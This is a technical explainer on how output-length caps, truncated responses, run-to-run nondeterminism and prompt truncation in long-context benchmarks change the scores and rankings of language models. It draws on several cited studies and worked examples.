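*An Empirical Study of LLM Reasoning Ability Under Strict Output Length Constraint* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 30 open-weight models both by cutting off their output when the token budget ran out and by requesting an answer shortly before that point. For the request, the prompt instructed the model to answer at once if the phrase "Time's Up!" appeared. The software inserted the phrase 25 tokens before the budget ran out, leaving those tokens for the answer.

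On both GSM8K and MATH-500, the request produced higher scores than the ordinary cut at smaller budgets, and the scores converged or crossed as the budget grew. The ordinary cap evidently stopped models before they wrote some correct answers they could have given.

The form of the prompt mattered a lot at small budgets. With a limit of 150 tokens on GSM8K, Qwen-2.5-32B scored 56.3% when asked to work step by step and 88.8% when asked for a quick answer followed by a check. A 32B reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 gained much less, from 72.3% to 76.7%. Sun and colleagues point out that these distilled models begin with a block of reasoning whatever the prompt asks for, so the quick answer does not come first.

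Reasoning models also needed higher token caps to reach their best scores. The 14B distilled model scored 78.6% on MATH-500 with a cap of 4,096 tokens, about the same as the ordinary Qwen-2.5-14B at 79.0%, but it reached 87.4% with a cap of 8,192.

*Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues, 2026) tests how useful a partial chain of reasoning is. Five Qwen3 and gpt-oss models first reasoned to the end on multiple-choice questions. The researchers then cut each chain at every tenth of its length, fed the opening part back to the model and made it choose an answer immediately.

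On GPQA Diamond, accuracy rose from 30.8–42.3% with no reasoning to 49.0–73.1% with all of it. On MMLU-Pro, a broader benchmark with ten choices per question, it rose from 40.4–50.4% to 61.1–79.4%. Accuracy rose most steeply after the first 60% of the reasoning, so cutting the last part lowered it especially sharply.

The extra text did not help merely by adding length. The table shows how accuracy changed from the no-reasoning baseline when Ballon and colleagues inserted other text of the same length.

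| Text given to the model | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| Its own reasoning | +18.1 to +33.1 |
| The same tokens in random order | +0.3 to +10.8 |
| Random tokens | −3.9 to +4.2 |
| Reasoning about another question | −18.4 to +3.0 |

More reasoning did not always help. On GPQA Diamond, 7–11% of the questions went from right with no reasoning to wrong with the full reasoning.

Partial reasoning generally helped in Ballon and colleagues' study but hurt in Nie and colleagues' 256-token test, probably in large part because the baselines differed. Ballon and colleagues compared partial reasoning with choosing a letter immediately, while Nie and colleagues compared it with a response that had room to work through the problem.

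The number of tokens in a tenth of the reasoning also varies from response to response. Cutting every response at 50% gives the most tokens to the questions with the longest reasoning, whereas a cap gives every question the same maximum. An evaluator therefore cannot use these curves to determine what a model would score at a particular cap.

### Stating a budget or setting an effort level

Asking a model in the prompt to keep its reasoning short does not enforce a limit. Verma asked two Qwen3 models to stay within a given number of thinking tokens on GSM8K and counted how many they used.

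| Tokens requested | Qwen3-8B used | Qwen3-30B-A3B used |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 433 | 397 |
| 512 | 667 | 479 |
| 1,024 | 735 | 565 |

Qwen3-8B exceeded the requested 256-token budget on 82.5% of problems. An evaluator who stated that budget and enforced it as a cap would have cut off most of the responses. The models used more tokens when the stated budget rose, but not in proportion, and accuracy barely changed.

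Other models and wordings give different results. *From Long to Short* (2025) gave Llama-3.1-8B a limit on steps instead of tokens on MATH-500, and its responses became noticeably longer as the limit loosened. Under tight limits, most of the shortest responses tended to be wrong. A model can therefore keep to a limit without solving the problem.

A model may give a shorter response because it reasons more efficiently or because it stops sooner. Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026), in *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, tried to distinguish the two. They ran the same question under different instructions or settings, stopped both runs after the same number of reasoning tokens, and compared the answers available at that point. If a run had already finished, they used its final answer.

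A prompt that stated a token budget and asked for concision shortened Qwen3-14B's typical reasoning by 12–17%. The size of the stated budget had little effect, since raising it from 512 to 16,384 tokens increased median reasoning length on GPQA Diamond only from 3,740.5 to 3,925 tokens. When both runs stopped at the same point, accuracy changed by −0.5 to +1.3 points on GPQA Diamond and by −0.9 to +2.0 on MMLU-Pro.

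An instruction to be concise and give a usable answer early worked better, raising MMLU-Pro accuracy from 59.7% to 63.5% when runs were stopped at 512 tokens. Part of the gain came from runs finishing earlier, as the share that had finished with a correct answer rose from 18.2% to 31.9%. But accuracy was still 2.7 points higher where neither the run with the instruction nor the run without it had finished, so the instruction probably improved the early reasoning too. At 2,048 tokens, the overall gain was only 1.0 point and could have been chance.

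Some models are trained to reason at different effort levels. Carlon and colleagues compared the low, medium and high levels of two of them, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. When they cut off high-effort reasoning at the length where a lower-effort run had finished, the lower-effort answers were 14.5–26.3 points more accurate.

When output was cut off at 512 tokens, lower effort led high effort by 2.8–19.0 points. Questions that only lower effort finished contributed 3.4–15.8 points of that lead, and questions that neither finished contributed −1.0 to +3.2 points. Lower effort led mainly because it finished in time, and high effort could be more accurate when allowed to finish.

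Commercial effort settings also don't set a fixed number of tokens. OpenAI's current documentation, which uses GPT-6.2 Astra as its example, describes `reasoning.effort` as guiding how much a model thinks. Depending on the model, the values can include none, minimal, low, medium, high, xhigh and max. Lower values favour speed and fewer tokens. An evaluator who raises the effort without raising the cap may lower the score, because more responses reach the cap before they finish.

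### When a model labelled "instruct" reasons at length

Developers often release an "instruct" version of a model for direct answers and a "thinking" version for long reasoning, but the instruct version may still reason at length in its ordinary output.

*Disable “Thinking,” Still Get Thousands of Tokens* (Marie, 2026) uses the later Qwen3 Instruct models as an example of non-thinking models that still reason at length. The original Qwen3 models did moderately well on AIME with their thinking switch off. Qwen3 4B Instruct 2507, a later version marketed as non-thinking, scored nearly 30 points higher. On AIME-like problems it wrote thousands of tokens, with false starts and questions to itself, before it answered. Marie found similar behaviour in several other recent instruct models, though the amount of hidden reasoning varied widely.

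At least part of that jump may therefore come from longer responses. A cap suited to short, direct answers could remove much of the gain, while a higher cap would let an instruct model reason at length in a comparison meant to exclude reasoning. Even turning thinking off in a model that has that setting does not guarantee short responses. In Nie and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-8B with thinking off still failed to finish 23.8% of its MATH-500 responses within 1,024 tokens.

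## How unequal truncation changes model rankings

Under a shared cap, a model's score depends on how often it finishes and how often it is right when it does. If truncated responses score zero, the earlier formula for splitting a score reduces to:

all-items accuracy = share finished × completed-only accuracy

All-items accuracy divides the correct answers by all the questions. Completed-only accuracy divides them by the questions on which the model finished its response.

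Suppose model X finishes 95% of its responses and gets 80% of those right, while model Y finishes 70% and gets 90% of those right.

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Share finished | 95% | 70% |
| Completed-only accuracy | 80% | 90% |
| All-items accuracy | 76% | 63% |
| Possible accuracy without a cap | 76–81% | 63–93% |

X leads by 13 points on all items and Y leads by 10 on completed ones, but neither lead shows which model would score higher without a cap. X's unfinished responses could add at most 5 points to its score, while Y's could add up to 30. However X did on its unfinished responses, Y would win if it got more than 60% of its own right and lose if it got less than 43% right.

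These bounds assume that removing the cap would not change any finished response, that a response that never ends counts as wrong, and that no truncated response has already earned a point. When an answer extracted from unfinished text does earn a point, as in Verma's sweep, the model might have changed that answer if it had continued, so the lower bound falls to the share of responses that were both finished and correct. The bounds apply to one set of responses to one set of questions and do not include sampling error.

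### Why completed-only accuracy is usually too high

Accuracy among completed responses matches accuracy without a length cap only if the truncated responses would have been right equally often. They usually would not have been, because models tend to write more on problems they find hard, as they did in Nie and colleagues' experiments.

The bias tends to be larger for the model that finishes less often. Y's 90% probably comes from easier questions than X's 80%, so switching to completed-only accuracy can replace a penalty for long responses with a reward for not finishing hard questions. Comparing the models only on questions that both finished removes this mismatch, but those questions are still likely to be easy. The bias can also lower a model's score if the model gives short, wrong answers to hard questions.

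### Correct, incorrect or unfinished

Competing-risks models are the standard tool in medical statistics for studies in which patients can die of several causes and some are still alive at the end. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (Jiang, Fang and Yu, 2026) applies such a model to language models, with output tokens in place of time. A response can end correctly or incorrectly, and whichever happens first rules out the other. A truncated response is "censored", meaning that we know it lasted until the cap but not how it would have ended.

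Each kind of ending has a hazard, which is the rate at which responses still unfinished after u tokens end in that way at that point. Call the hazards h₁(u) for correct endings and h₂(u) for incorrect ones, and let S(u) be the probability that a response is still unfinished after u tokens. The probability of a correct ending within a cap of B tokens is then:

F₁(B) = ∫₀ᴮ S(u) h₁(u) du, where S(u) = exp(−∫₀ᵘ [h₁(v) + h₂(v)] dv)

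The integral adds up, token by token, the chance that the response lasts that long and then ends correctly. Replacing h₁ with h₂ in the first integral gives F₂(B), the probability of an incorrect ending. The sum F₁ + F₂ + S is always 1. All-items accuracy at cap B is F₁(B), and completed-only accuracy is F₁(B) / (F₁(B) + F₂(B)).

Suppose that out of 100 responses, 40 end correctly and 5 incorrectly within the first 1,000 tokens. Over the next 1,000 tokens, 40% of the remaining 55 (22 responses) end correctly and 20% (11 responses) end incorrectly. At a cap of 2,000 tokens, 62% have ended correctly (F₁), 16% have ended incorrectly (F₂), and 22% are unfinished (S). Raising the cap from 1,000 to 2,000 tokens increases all-items accuracy from 40% to 62% but lowers completed-only accuracy from 89% to 79%, because only two-thirds of the responses that ended after the first 1,000 tokens were correct.

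Jiang and colleagues fitted the model to 278,700 responses. Ten model configurations each answered 2,787 questions from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics problems, ten times. Thinking mode was off, and responses were capped at 4,096 tokens, which 3.4% of them reached. In every configuration, the hazard of a correct ending rose early and then declined. For Gemma4 31B and some of the Qwen models, the hazard of an incorrect ending eventually exceeded it, so on a typical question the responses that finished latest were more often wrong than right. For Gemma4 31B, these late responses were very different from the rest, since 97.6% of its finished responses overall were correct.

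The model can use responses collected at one cap to estimate the score, the share of unfinished responses, and the average number of tokens used at any smaller cap. It can also predict these for new questions from their text. On the 1,387 held-out questions, it predicted an average share of correct endings at the full cap close to the observed share, but too few incorrect endings and too many unfinished responses. It also fitted less well within individual difficulty levels.

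An evaluator who only wants scores at smaller caps for questions already answered can count the responses that finished correctly within B tokens, which gives F₁(B) directly without the fitted model. Both methods assume that a different cap would not have changed the text before the cutoff.

Neither method can determine what happens beyond the cap. In the example, the records up to 2,000 tokens would be the same whether the 22 unfinished responses were all about to reach correct answers or were all stuck in loops. Extending the hazard curves past the last observation would require guessing their shape, and Jiang and colleagues model only the observed range. Nohara and colleagues found that most responses longer than 32K tokens also passed 64K, so an optimistic guess could be badly wrong.

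### A reversal in measured scores

The published counts for the test questions include a real case like the X and Y example. The table shows the five models with the highest all-items accuracy, each with 13,870 responses. The last column gives the upper bound, which counts every truncated response as correct.

| Model | Truncated | All-items accuracy | Completed-only accuracy | Possible range without a cap |
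|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4 31B | 0.3% | 97.3% | 97.6% | 97.3–97.6% |
| Qwen3.6 35B | 3.3% | 94.8% | 98.1% | 94.8–98.1% |
| Gemma4 26B | 3.6% | 94.7% | 98.2% | 94.7–98.3% |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 6.8% | 91.6% | 98.4% | 91.6–98.5% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 9.7% | 88.2% | 97.7% | 88.2–97.9% |

Gemma4 31B ranks first when all items are counted, but last of these five models when only completed items are counted. With the same change, Qwen3.5 35B moves from fourth to first. More than four-fifths of Qwen3.5 35B's failures were responses that hit the length cap. The share was below 1% for Qwen2.5 14B, one of the weaker models, which nearly always finished its responses but was often wrong.

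To match Gemma4 31B's 97.3% without a cap, Qwen3.5 35B would need to get 83% of its truncated responses right, and Qwen3.6 35B would need 75%. Both might manage this, because in the fitted hazards their late-finishing responses were still more often right than wrong up to 4,096 tokens. But that only puts accuracy above 50%, and the truncated responses may well be less accurate than those that finished late. Gemma4 31B would probably keep its lead, though the counts do not prove it.

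The order of the five weaker models is much more secure because their possible ranges don't overlap. The ranges run from 74.2–74.9% for Qwen2.5 7B to 87.3–88.3% for Qwen3 14B. These five would stay in the same order on this set of responses no matter how the truncated ones would have ended.

### Four models at seven caps

Guedes de Souza and Panisson (2026), in *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them*, varied the cap directly. They ran Llama-3 8B, Qwen-3 32B, Llama-3.3 70B and GPT-OSS 20B on 2,017 questions from GSM8K, MATH-500 and GPQA Diamond. Each model answered every question under seven caps, doubling from 64 to 4,096 tokens, giving 56,476 responses. They set the temperature to zero, which should mean greedy decoding, and gave truncated responses a score of zero.

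They compared the top two models at each cap with McNemar's test. The test uses only the questions that exactly one of the two models got right, and measures whether they are split between the models more unevenly than chance would produce. A χ² above about 3.8 corresponds to p < 0.05, and one above about 6.6 to p < 0.01.

| Benchmark | Cap | Leader | Runner-up | Their scores | χ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
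| GSM8K | 256 | Llama-3.3 70B | GPT-OSS 20B | 62.4% and 48.6% | 59.57 |
| GSM8K | 512 | GPT-OSS 20B | Llama-3.3 70B | 79.2% and 76.6% | 2.78 |
| GSM8K | 1,024 | GPT-OSS 20B | Qwen-3 32B | 92.3% and 80.2% | 86.12 |
| GSM8K | 4,096 | GPT-OSS 20B | Qwen-3 32B | 94.9% and 91.7% | 15.86 |
| MATH-500 | 256 | Llama-3.3 70B | Llama-3 8B | 21.3% and 13.5% | 16.41 |
| MATH-500 | 512 | Llama-3.3 70B | GPT-OSS 20B | 49.4% and 30.0% | 70.51 |
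| MATH-500 | 1,024 | Llama-3.3 70B | GPT-OSS 20B | 63.3% and 48.2% | 43.81 |
| MATH-500 | 4,096 | GPT-OSS 20B | Llama-3.3 70B | 70.8% and 67.1% | 2.54 |
| GPQA Diamond | 256 | Llama-3 8B | Llama-3.3 70B | 7.1% and 4.5% | 1.07 |
| GPQA Diamond | 512 | Llama-3 8B | Llama-3.3 70B | 21.2% and 13.6% | 4.56 |
| GPQA Diamond | 1,024 | Llama-3.3 70B | GPT-OSS 20B | 40.9% and 27.8% | 9.47 |
| GPQA Diamond | 4,096 | GPT-OSS 20B | Llama-3.3 70B | 51.0% and 50.0% | 0.02 |

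The top-ranked model changes with the token limit on all three benchmarks. Guedes de Souza and Panisson report these reversals as significant at p < 0.01 on each benchmark, but their tests fully support that only on GSM8K, where Llama-3.3 70B clearly leads at 256 tokens and GPT-OSS 20B clearly leads at 1,024 and above. On MATH-500, GPT-OSS's lead at 4,096 could easily be due to chance (p = 0.11). On GPQA Diamond, Llama-3 8B's lead at 512 has a p-value of about 0.03, which is weak evidence when it is one of a dozen tests, and the final change of leader depends on two questions out of 198.

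Llama-3 8B's winning 21.2% is also below the 25% expected from random guessing on four-way multiple choice. At that cap, the ranking mostly reflects how few tokens each model needs to reach an answer.

Truncation explains much of the change in rankings. Qwen-3 32B uses some of its allowed tokens for reasoning before it answers. On GSM8K, it ranked last with a 256-token cap, scoring 7.7%, and second with a 4,096-token cap. On GPQA Diamond, the largest cap still cut off 59.7% of its responses but only 0.5% of Llama-3.3 70B's. Guedes de Souza and Panisson left out dedicated reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 because a cap might affect their hidden reasoning differently. That concern seems to apply to some of the models they included, since Qwen-3 has a thinking mode and OpenAI trained GPT-OSS to reason at several effort levels.

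The answer extractor may also have affected the rankings. It looked for a number after four hash signs, so it may have missed correct answers in other formats. Llama-3.3 70B levelled off at 77.6% on GSM8K even though it finished nearly every response. In Verma's sweep, the much smaller Qwen3-8B scored 93% on the same problems.

### Questions that every model finished

To separate the effect of truncation from reasoning ability, Guedes de Souza and Panisson also compared the models only on questions that all four had finished. At 4,096 tokens, GPT-OSS 20B scored 95.9% and Qwen-3 32B scored 93.2% on the 1,264 remaining GSM8K problems (χ² = 12.66, p < 0.001). On the 71 remaining GPQA Diamond questions, GPT-OSS scored 85.9% and Qwen-3 scored 64.8% (χ² = 9.33, p < 0.01).

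The 71 questions were unrepresentative of the full set. GPT-OSS got 61 of them right (86%), but its overall score implies that it got only 40 of the other 127 right (31%). Llama-3.3 70B scored almost the same as GPT-OSS on the full set but fell behind Qwen-3 on the 71 questions. The comparison is fair in that every model answers the same questions, but Qwen-3's truncations largely determined which questions were included.

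On MATH-500 with a 4,096-token budget, GPT-OSS 20B leads on all items with about 71%, but Qwen-3 32B leads on the items that all four models finished, with 86.7%. Guedes de Souza and Panisson conclude that GPT-OSS led because it finished more often, not because it reasoned better. They treat the first result as a measure of how well a model answers within the budget and the second as a measure of how well it answers given enough tokens.

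All-items accuracy does measure performance within the cap. The 86.7% leaves out every problem on which Qwen-3 hit the token limit, and nobody knows how it would have done on those with more tokens. Qwen-3 may be the better model without a cap, but this result doesn't establish that.

The reported scores for questions that both models finished were all measured at 4,096 tokens, so they show which model leads at that cap, not that the lead changes among finished responses. Such a change is unlikely, because if two models both finish a question within 512 tokens, a higher cap should not change either response or its score. A reversal must come from responses that finish only under the higher cap, or from text that varies between runs.

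### Do models lose correct answers when they have more room?

Guedes de Souza and Panisson also claim that a larger budget can cause a model to "overthink" and lose a correct answer. Depending on the model and benchmark, they found that 3.6–25.8% of questions were answered correctly at one budget and incorrectly at a larger one. When they excluded truncated responses, the range was still about 3–19%.

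They counted 1,193 cases in which the model finished its response both times. The paper describes these cases both as separate questions and as pairs of caps. They must be pairs, of which one question can supply several. Llama-3 8B has 550 of the cases on GSM8K. If each were a separate question, they would make up 42% of the problems, well above the highest share of affected questions the paper reports for any model.

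If a response finishes within the smaller cap, raising the cap should not change where it ends or what it answers, provided decoding is deterministic and the model doesn't know about the cap. So when both responses finished, the larger cap should not have added the extra tokens that, in the proposed explanation, derail a correct chain of reasoning.

The published prompts don't mention the cap, though the model could behave differently if they did. Their wording is the same at every cap, with instructions to work step by step, show complete reasoning and put the final answer after four hash signs.

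Something other than the cap must have changed the text, and Qwen-3 32B's results on GSM8K support this. Its share of lost answers fell from 11.7% to 3.3% when truncated responses were excluded. On the other 8.4%, about 110 problems, the model had apparently finished with a correct answer under one cap but was cut off under a larger one. This could not happen if the text were the same under both caps. The only other explanation is that some truncated responses were scored as correct, against the paper's stated rule.

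The serving set-up could easily have changed the text. Groq, Cerebras and SambaNova, which each run models on their own specialised chips, all served Llama-3 8B, and two of them served Qwen-3 32B. If requests at different caps went to different companies, the hardware changed along with the cap.

A model's score can vary with the service that hosts it. In *Token Arena*, Gao, Wang and Yu (2026) tested 19 services running gpt-oss-120B and found scores between 41.5% and 51.0% on the AIME 2025 competition problems. On MATH-500, services that ran the model at reduced numerical precision scored on average 5.5 points lower than those at the reference precision.

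Switching companies can't fully explain this, because a single company served Llama-3.3 70B, which still had 297 of the 1,193 pairs. Qwen-3 32B had only 78, but it also had fewer chances to lose an answer because it rarely finished at the smaller caps.

### How the same request can give different answers

Even a single service can return different text for the same request at temperature zero. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, trace this to rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order depends on the type and number of processors and on how many requests the system handles together. The resulting difference can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks. In one example, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run, but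 in another run "have" was slightly more likely, at 46.65% to 46.64%. Once one token differs, everything after it can differ too. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) similarly found that numerical variation matters most for tokens with probabilities between about 0.2 and 0.8.

Yuan and colleagues ran four models with greedy decoding under 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. One was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Guedes de Souza and Panisson call Llama-3 8B. At the commonly used 16-bit precision, its MATH-500 score had a standard deviation of 0.94 points, and its response length on a given problem had an average standard deviation of 124 tokens. At 32-bit precision, these fell to 0.13 points and about 3 tokens.

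Run-to-run variation with a standard deviation of 0.94 points could account for hundreds of lost answers, because gains and losses largely cancel in the total score. Suppose each problem whose result differs between two runs is equally likely to be a gain or a loss, independently of the others. On 500 problems, a standard deviation of 0.94 points would then mean that about 44 results differ between two typical runs, with about 22 going from right to wrong. The four largest caps make six pairs, so if every response finished within those caps, rounding alone would produce about 130 lost answers. Guedes de Souza and Panisson found 88 for this model on this benchmark. The estimate is rough, but it gives the right order of magnitude without assuming that overthinking caused any losses.

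Repeated runs on hosted services vary at least as much on some tasks. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, sent the same multiple-choice questions to five models ten times at temperature zero. The share of questions that Llama-3-8B got right in some runs and wrong in others ranged from 1.8% on public relations to 46% on college mathematics. For Llama-3-70B, it ranged from 1.6% to 63%. Some of this variation may come from their answer parser, which they describe as partly hard-coded. When they ran the 8B model on their own processors without the usual speed optimizations, it was deterministic.

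Other measurements are lower. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found verdict flip rates of 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini across repeated calls at temperature zero. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) found distinct outputs in about 9% of repeated runs of Llama-3.1-8B and 24% of GPT-4o-mini's. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026) repeated each of 500 questions about supplied texts 50 times. The wording differed only 1–7% of the time, and the meaning stayed the same in more than 99% of cases.

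Response length probably accounts for part of the spread. Atil and colleagues found that longer outputs were less stable, and near-ties have many more chances to occur in a step-by-step solution than in a short answer.

Guedes de Souza and Panisson also sort their questions in a way that hides random variation. They label a change from right to wrong as overthinking, but a change from wrong to right as a benefit of the larger budget, even if both responses finished. Random variation would produce changes in both directions. Llama-3.3 70B had 159 right-to-wrong pairs on GSM8K, yet its overall score rose from 76.3% at 1,024 tokens to 77.6% at 4,096, so gains at least matched losses over that range. Different models also rarely lost answers on the same questions, which Guedes de Souza and Panisson take as a sign that overthinking is specific to each model. Random variation would give a similar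 pattern if the questions a model gets right only some of the time differ from model to model.

In Verma's sweep, by contrast, the model lost only one correct answer between caps of 1,024 and 4,096 tokens.

Overthinking may still be real, since the models in Ballon and colleagues' study answered some questions correctly with no reasoning but incorrectly with their full reasoning. However, that experiment changed how much reasoning the models saw before answering, and raising a cap that the output never reaches does not. To test whether the cap has an effect, an evaluator could repeat the run several times at each cap and check whether answers differ more between caps than between runs at the same cap. The evaluator could instead use software that makes output exactly repeatable, but it runs more slowly, according to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026).

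Truncation can turn Llama-3.3 70B's 14-point lead on GSM8K into a deficit of more than 15 points. Run-to-run variation of about a point is too small to cause that reversal, so the main finding about rankings still holds.

### Before and after training

An output cap can distort a comparison of a model before and after training, even though the tokenizer, context window and questions are the same. If training changes how much the model writes, the same cap affects the two versions differently.

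Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (*GlyphBench*, 2026) used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, to train Qwen3.5-4B on 100 text-based game tasks. They then tested it on Reasoning Gym, a set of automatically generated reasoning problems unrelated to the training. Each version of the model attempted each of 3,100 problems three times, with a cap of 32,768 tokens.

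| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 56.04% | 63.48% |
| Truncated | 22.55% | 6.54% |
| Mean response length | about 12,100 tokens | about 7,700 tokens |

After training, accuracy rose by 7.44 points (95% interval 6.55 to 8.34), while the truncation rate fell by 16 points. If no truncated response had scored, accuracy on completed responses would have fallen from 72.4% to 67.9%. That drop would not mean that training made the model worse, because the trained version finished many more problems, probably including harder ones. Both completed-only figures are upper limits, because truncated responses can still score if the evaluation can extract an answer from them.

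Without a cap, the original model could score as high as 78.6% and the trained one as high as 70.0%, so the trained model might not still be ahead. If the same share of each model's truncated responses would have been correct, the trained model's gain would disappear once that share reached about 46%.

Scores at other caps make that seem unlikely, at least for a moderately higher cap.

| Output cap | Before training | After training | Gain (points) |
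|---|---|---|---|
| 2K | 21.22% | 23.40% | +2.18 |
| 8K | 44.11% | 53.33% | +9.23 |
| 16K | 54.23% | 62.58% | +8.35 |
| 32K | 56.04% | 63.48% | +7.44 |

Doubling the cap from 16K to 32K raised the original model's score by less than two points and still left more than a fifth of its responses unfinished. Many of those responses may never have reached an answer. If so, training helped partly by teaching the model to stop. The gain from training is largest at 8K and shrinks at higher caps, as expected if part of it comes from finishing sooner. But each cap used fresh samples, so small differences between the gains may be due to chance.

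The trained model did not improve on a set of recent mathematics competitions with a cap of 65,500 tokens, scoring 78.42% against 78.55% before training. The higher cap may be one reason, but the problems were also different. Creus Castanyer and colleagues say their measurements of length and truncation do not show what caused the improvement on Reasoning Gym.

The cap also affected which kind of training looked best. Creus Castanyer and colleagues trained two more copies of the model, one on mathematics and one on programming. The mathematics version led on Reasoning Gym at 2K and 8K. At 16K the difference between it and the game-trained version was inconclusive, and at 32K the game-trained version led by 1.19 points.

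## Context-window limits in long prompts and agent runs

An output cap only affects the end of a response, but the context window may be too small for the prompt. Some services then refuse the request, and the evaluator has to count the question as wrong or leave it out. In other set-ups, the software removes part of the prompt and sends the rest, which is called prompt truncation.

Prompt truncation is harder to notice than a cut-off response because the model answers the shortened prompt and returns an ordinary stop reason. A benchmark run's truncation rate, if calculated from stop reasons, can be zero even when every prompt lost half its text.

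### What each kind of cut removes

A prompt for school math problems might contain 150 tokens of instructions, four worked examples of 700 tokens each, and a 250-token question, for a total of 3,200 tokens. If the model has a 4,096-token window and the evaluator reserves 2,048 tokens for the response, only 2,048 are left for the prompt, so 1,152 tokens of it must be cut.

| Cut from | What the model still sees | What it loses |
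|---|---|---|
| Start | End of example 2, examples 3 and 4, the question | Instructions, example 1, start of example 2 |
| Middle | Instructions, example 1, opening of example 2, last lines of example 3, example 4, the question | Most of examples 2 and 3 |
| End | Instructions, examples 1 and 2, most of example 3 | End of example 3, example 4, the question |

Cutting the start of a prompt with worked examples does the least harm, because the remaining examples still show the model how to lay out its answer, though any rule that appeared only in the instructions is lost. Cutting the middle keeps the instructions and the question but joins the start of one problem to the end of another's solution, so one of the examples now shows a wrong answer.

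Cutting the end of the prompt removes the question. The model will probably continue example 3, and the scorer will grade that output as an answer to the missing question. In a chat prompt, the cut also removes the marker that opens the model's turn.

The results table would list all three as "four-shot" (four examples in the prompt), although none of them was. Evaluation programs differ in which part of the prompt they cut. Tokenizers also differ, so the same prompt may fit in one model's context window but lose an example in another's.

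### Long documents cut from the middle

Prompt truncation matters most on benchmarks built from long documents. In *LongBench Pro*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested 46 models on 1,500 questions about English and Chinese documents, with 250 questions at each of six lengths from about 8,000 to 256,000 tokens. If a document was too long for a model, they removed text from the middle until the input fitted within the model's context window minus its output cap.

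The output cap was 1,000 tokens when models answered directly. When models reasoned first, the cap was 32,000 tokens for models with 256,000-token windows and usually 8,000 for models with smaller windows. A model with a 128,000-token window received at most 120,000 tokens of input, so it lost more than half of each 256,000-token document.

How much truncation lowers a score depends on the task. Some tasks need the whole text, such as putting nine shuffled parts of a story in order. Others need only one paragraph, and the model can still answer if that paragraph was near the beginning or the end.

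Chen and colleagues conclude that training for long contexts helps more than making a model larger. One of their examples is Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507, which scored 54.52 out of 100 against 51.12 for the slightly larger Qwen3-32B. But the first model could read up to 224,000 tokens and write 32,000, while the second could read 120,000 and write 8,000.

The output cap probably isn't the main reason for the gap. When both models answered directly with a cap of 1,000 tokens, the scores were 43.84 and 40.28, a similar gap. The models still saw different amounts of the document, so the comparison cannot show whether the higher-scoring model used long text better or simply received more of it.

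Chen and colleagues compared two input limits for GLM-4.6, which has an advertised window of 198,000 tokens. The table shows the model's scores when it answered directly.

| Input limit | 8K | 16K | 32K | 64K | 128K | 256K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 190K tokens | 53.74 | 50.76 | 51.93 | 45.60 | 37.73 | 2.55 |
| 120K tokens | 53.98 | 49.88 | 52.26 | 46.18 | 38.68 | 34.14 |

On the longest documents, the model scored 34.14 when given less than half the text and 2.55 when given about three-quarters. Chen and colleagues report that its output became unstable as the input approached 190,000 tokens. The cause could be the model or the software running it. At lengths up to 64K, neither limit cut any text, so the score differences of up to 0.9 points at those lengths are a rough measure of how much the scores vary by chance.

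Each length has the same number of questions, so the overall score is the average of the row. GLM-4.6 scores 40.4 with the higher limit and 45.9 with the lower one. The previous version, GLM-4.5, scored 43.0 with an input limit of 120,000 tokens. The new version therefore looks worse than the old one with the higher limit and better with the lower one.

The output cap also caused problems. Chen and colleagues ran every question three times, and 538 of MiniMax-M2's 4,500 responses (12%) were far longer than 8,000 tokens. To avoid many failures, they gave MiniMax-M2, GLM-4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2 an input limit of 120,000 tokens and an output cap of 32,000.

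Reasoning models with 128,000-token windows kept the output cap of 8,000 tokens. Raising it to 32,000 would have left only 96,000 tokens for the document, so the evaluator has to choose between truncating the document and cutting off answers. DeepSeek-R1-0528, one of these models, scored 61.89, while DeepSeek-V3.2, whose output cap was four times as high, scored 67.82. Some of that gap may come from the cap.

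### Advertised and usable windows

The advertised window is the amount of text a model accepts, which can be far more than it handles well, as GLM-4.6's collapse shows. MiniMax-Text-01 advertises a window of 4 million tokens, yet it scored 45.00 overall on LongBench Pro, below many models with windows of 128,000 tokens. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored much higher, with 74.50 on the shortest documents and 71.77 on the longest.

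Verma defines a model's usable length, or effective context, as the longest tested length at which its score on a given task stays at or above a chosen threshold. The usable length can therefore vary with the task and the threshold.

Three tests of Qwen models show how much these lengths can differ. The models had to find four facts planted in a long text in the first test, identify the most common words in the second, and follow a value through six dependent updates scattered across the text in the third. The table shows the number of correct answers out of 30.

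| Prompt length | 8B, find facts | 8B, common words | 8B, six updates | 14B, six updates | 32B, six updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2K | 30 | 29 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 16K | 30 | 29 | 9 | 30 | 30 |
| 28K | 30 | 27 | 10 | 30 | 30 |

Qwen3-8B has a native window of about 32,000 tokens. With a threshold of 85%, its usable length is at least 28,000 tokens on the fact-finding and common-words tasks, but between 2,000 and 16,000 on the task with six updates. The larger models scored well throughout, so a benchmark with 16,000-token prompts could show a gap of almost zero or 70 points between the 8B and 14B models, depending on the task.

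The placement of the facts also matters. In an earlier version of the fact-finding test, Qwen3-8B found every fact in 25% of trials with four facts and in 85% of trials with eight, although finding eight should be harder. Verma discarded that version after discovering that the eight-fact trials had more facts near the end of the text.

Models' usable context length has long fallen short of their advertised length. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a 2024 study of 17 models with advertised windows of at least 32,000 tokens. Only about half performed satisfactorily at that length.

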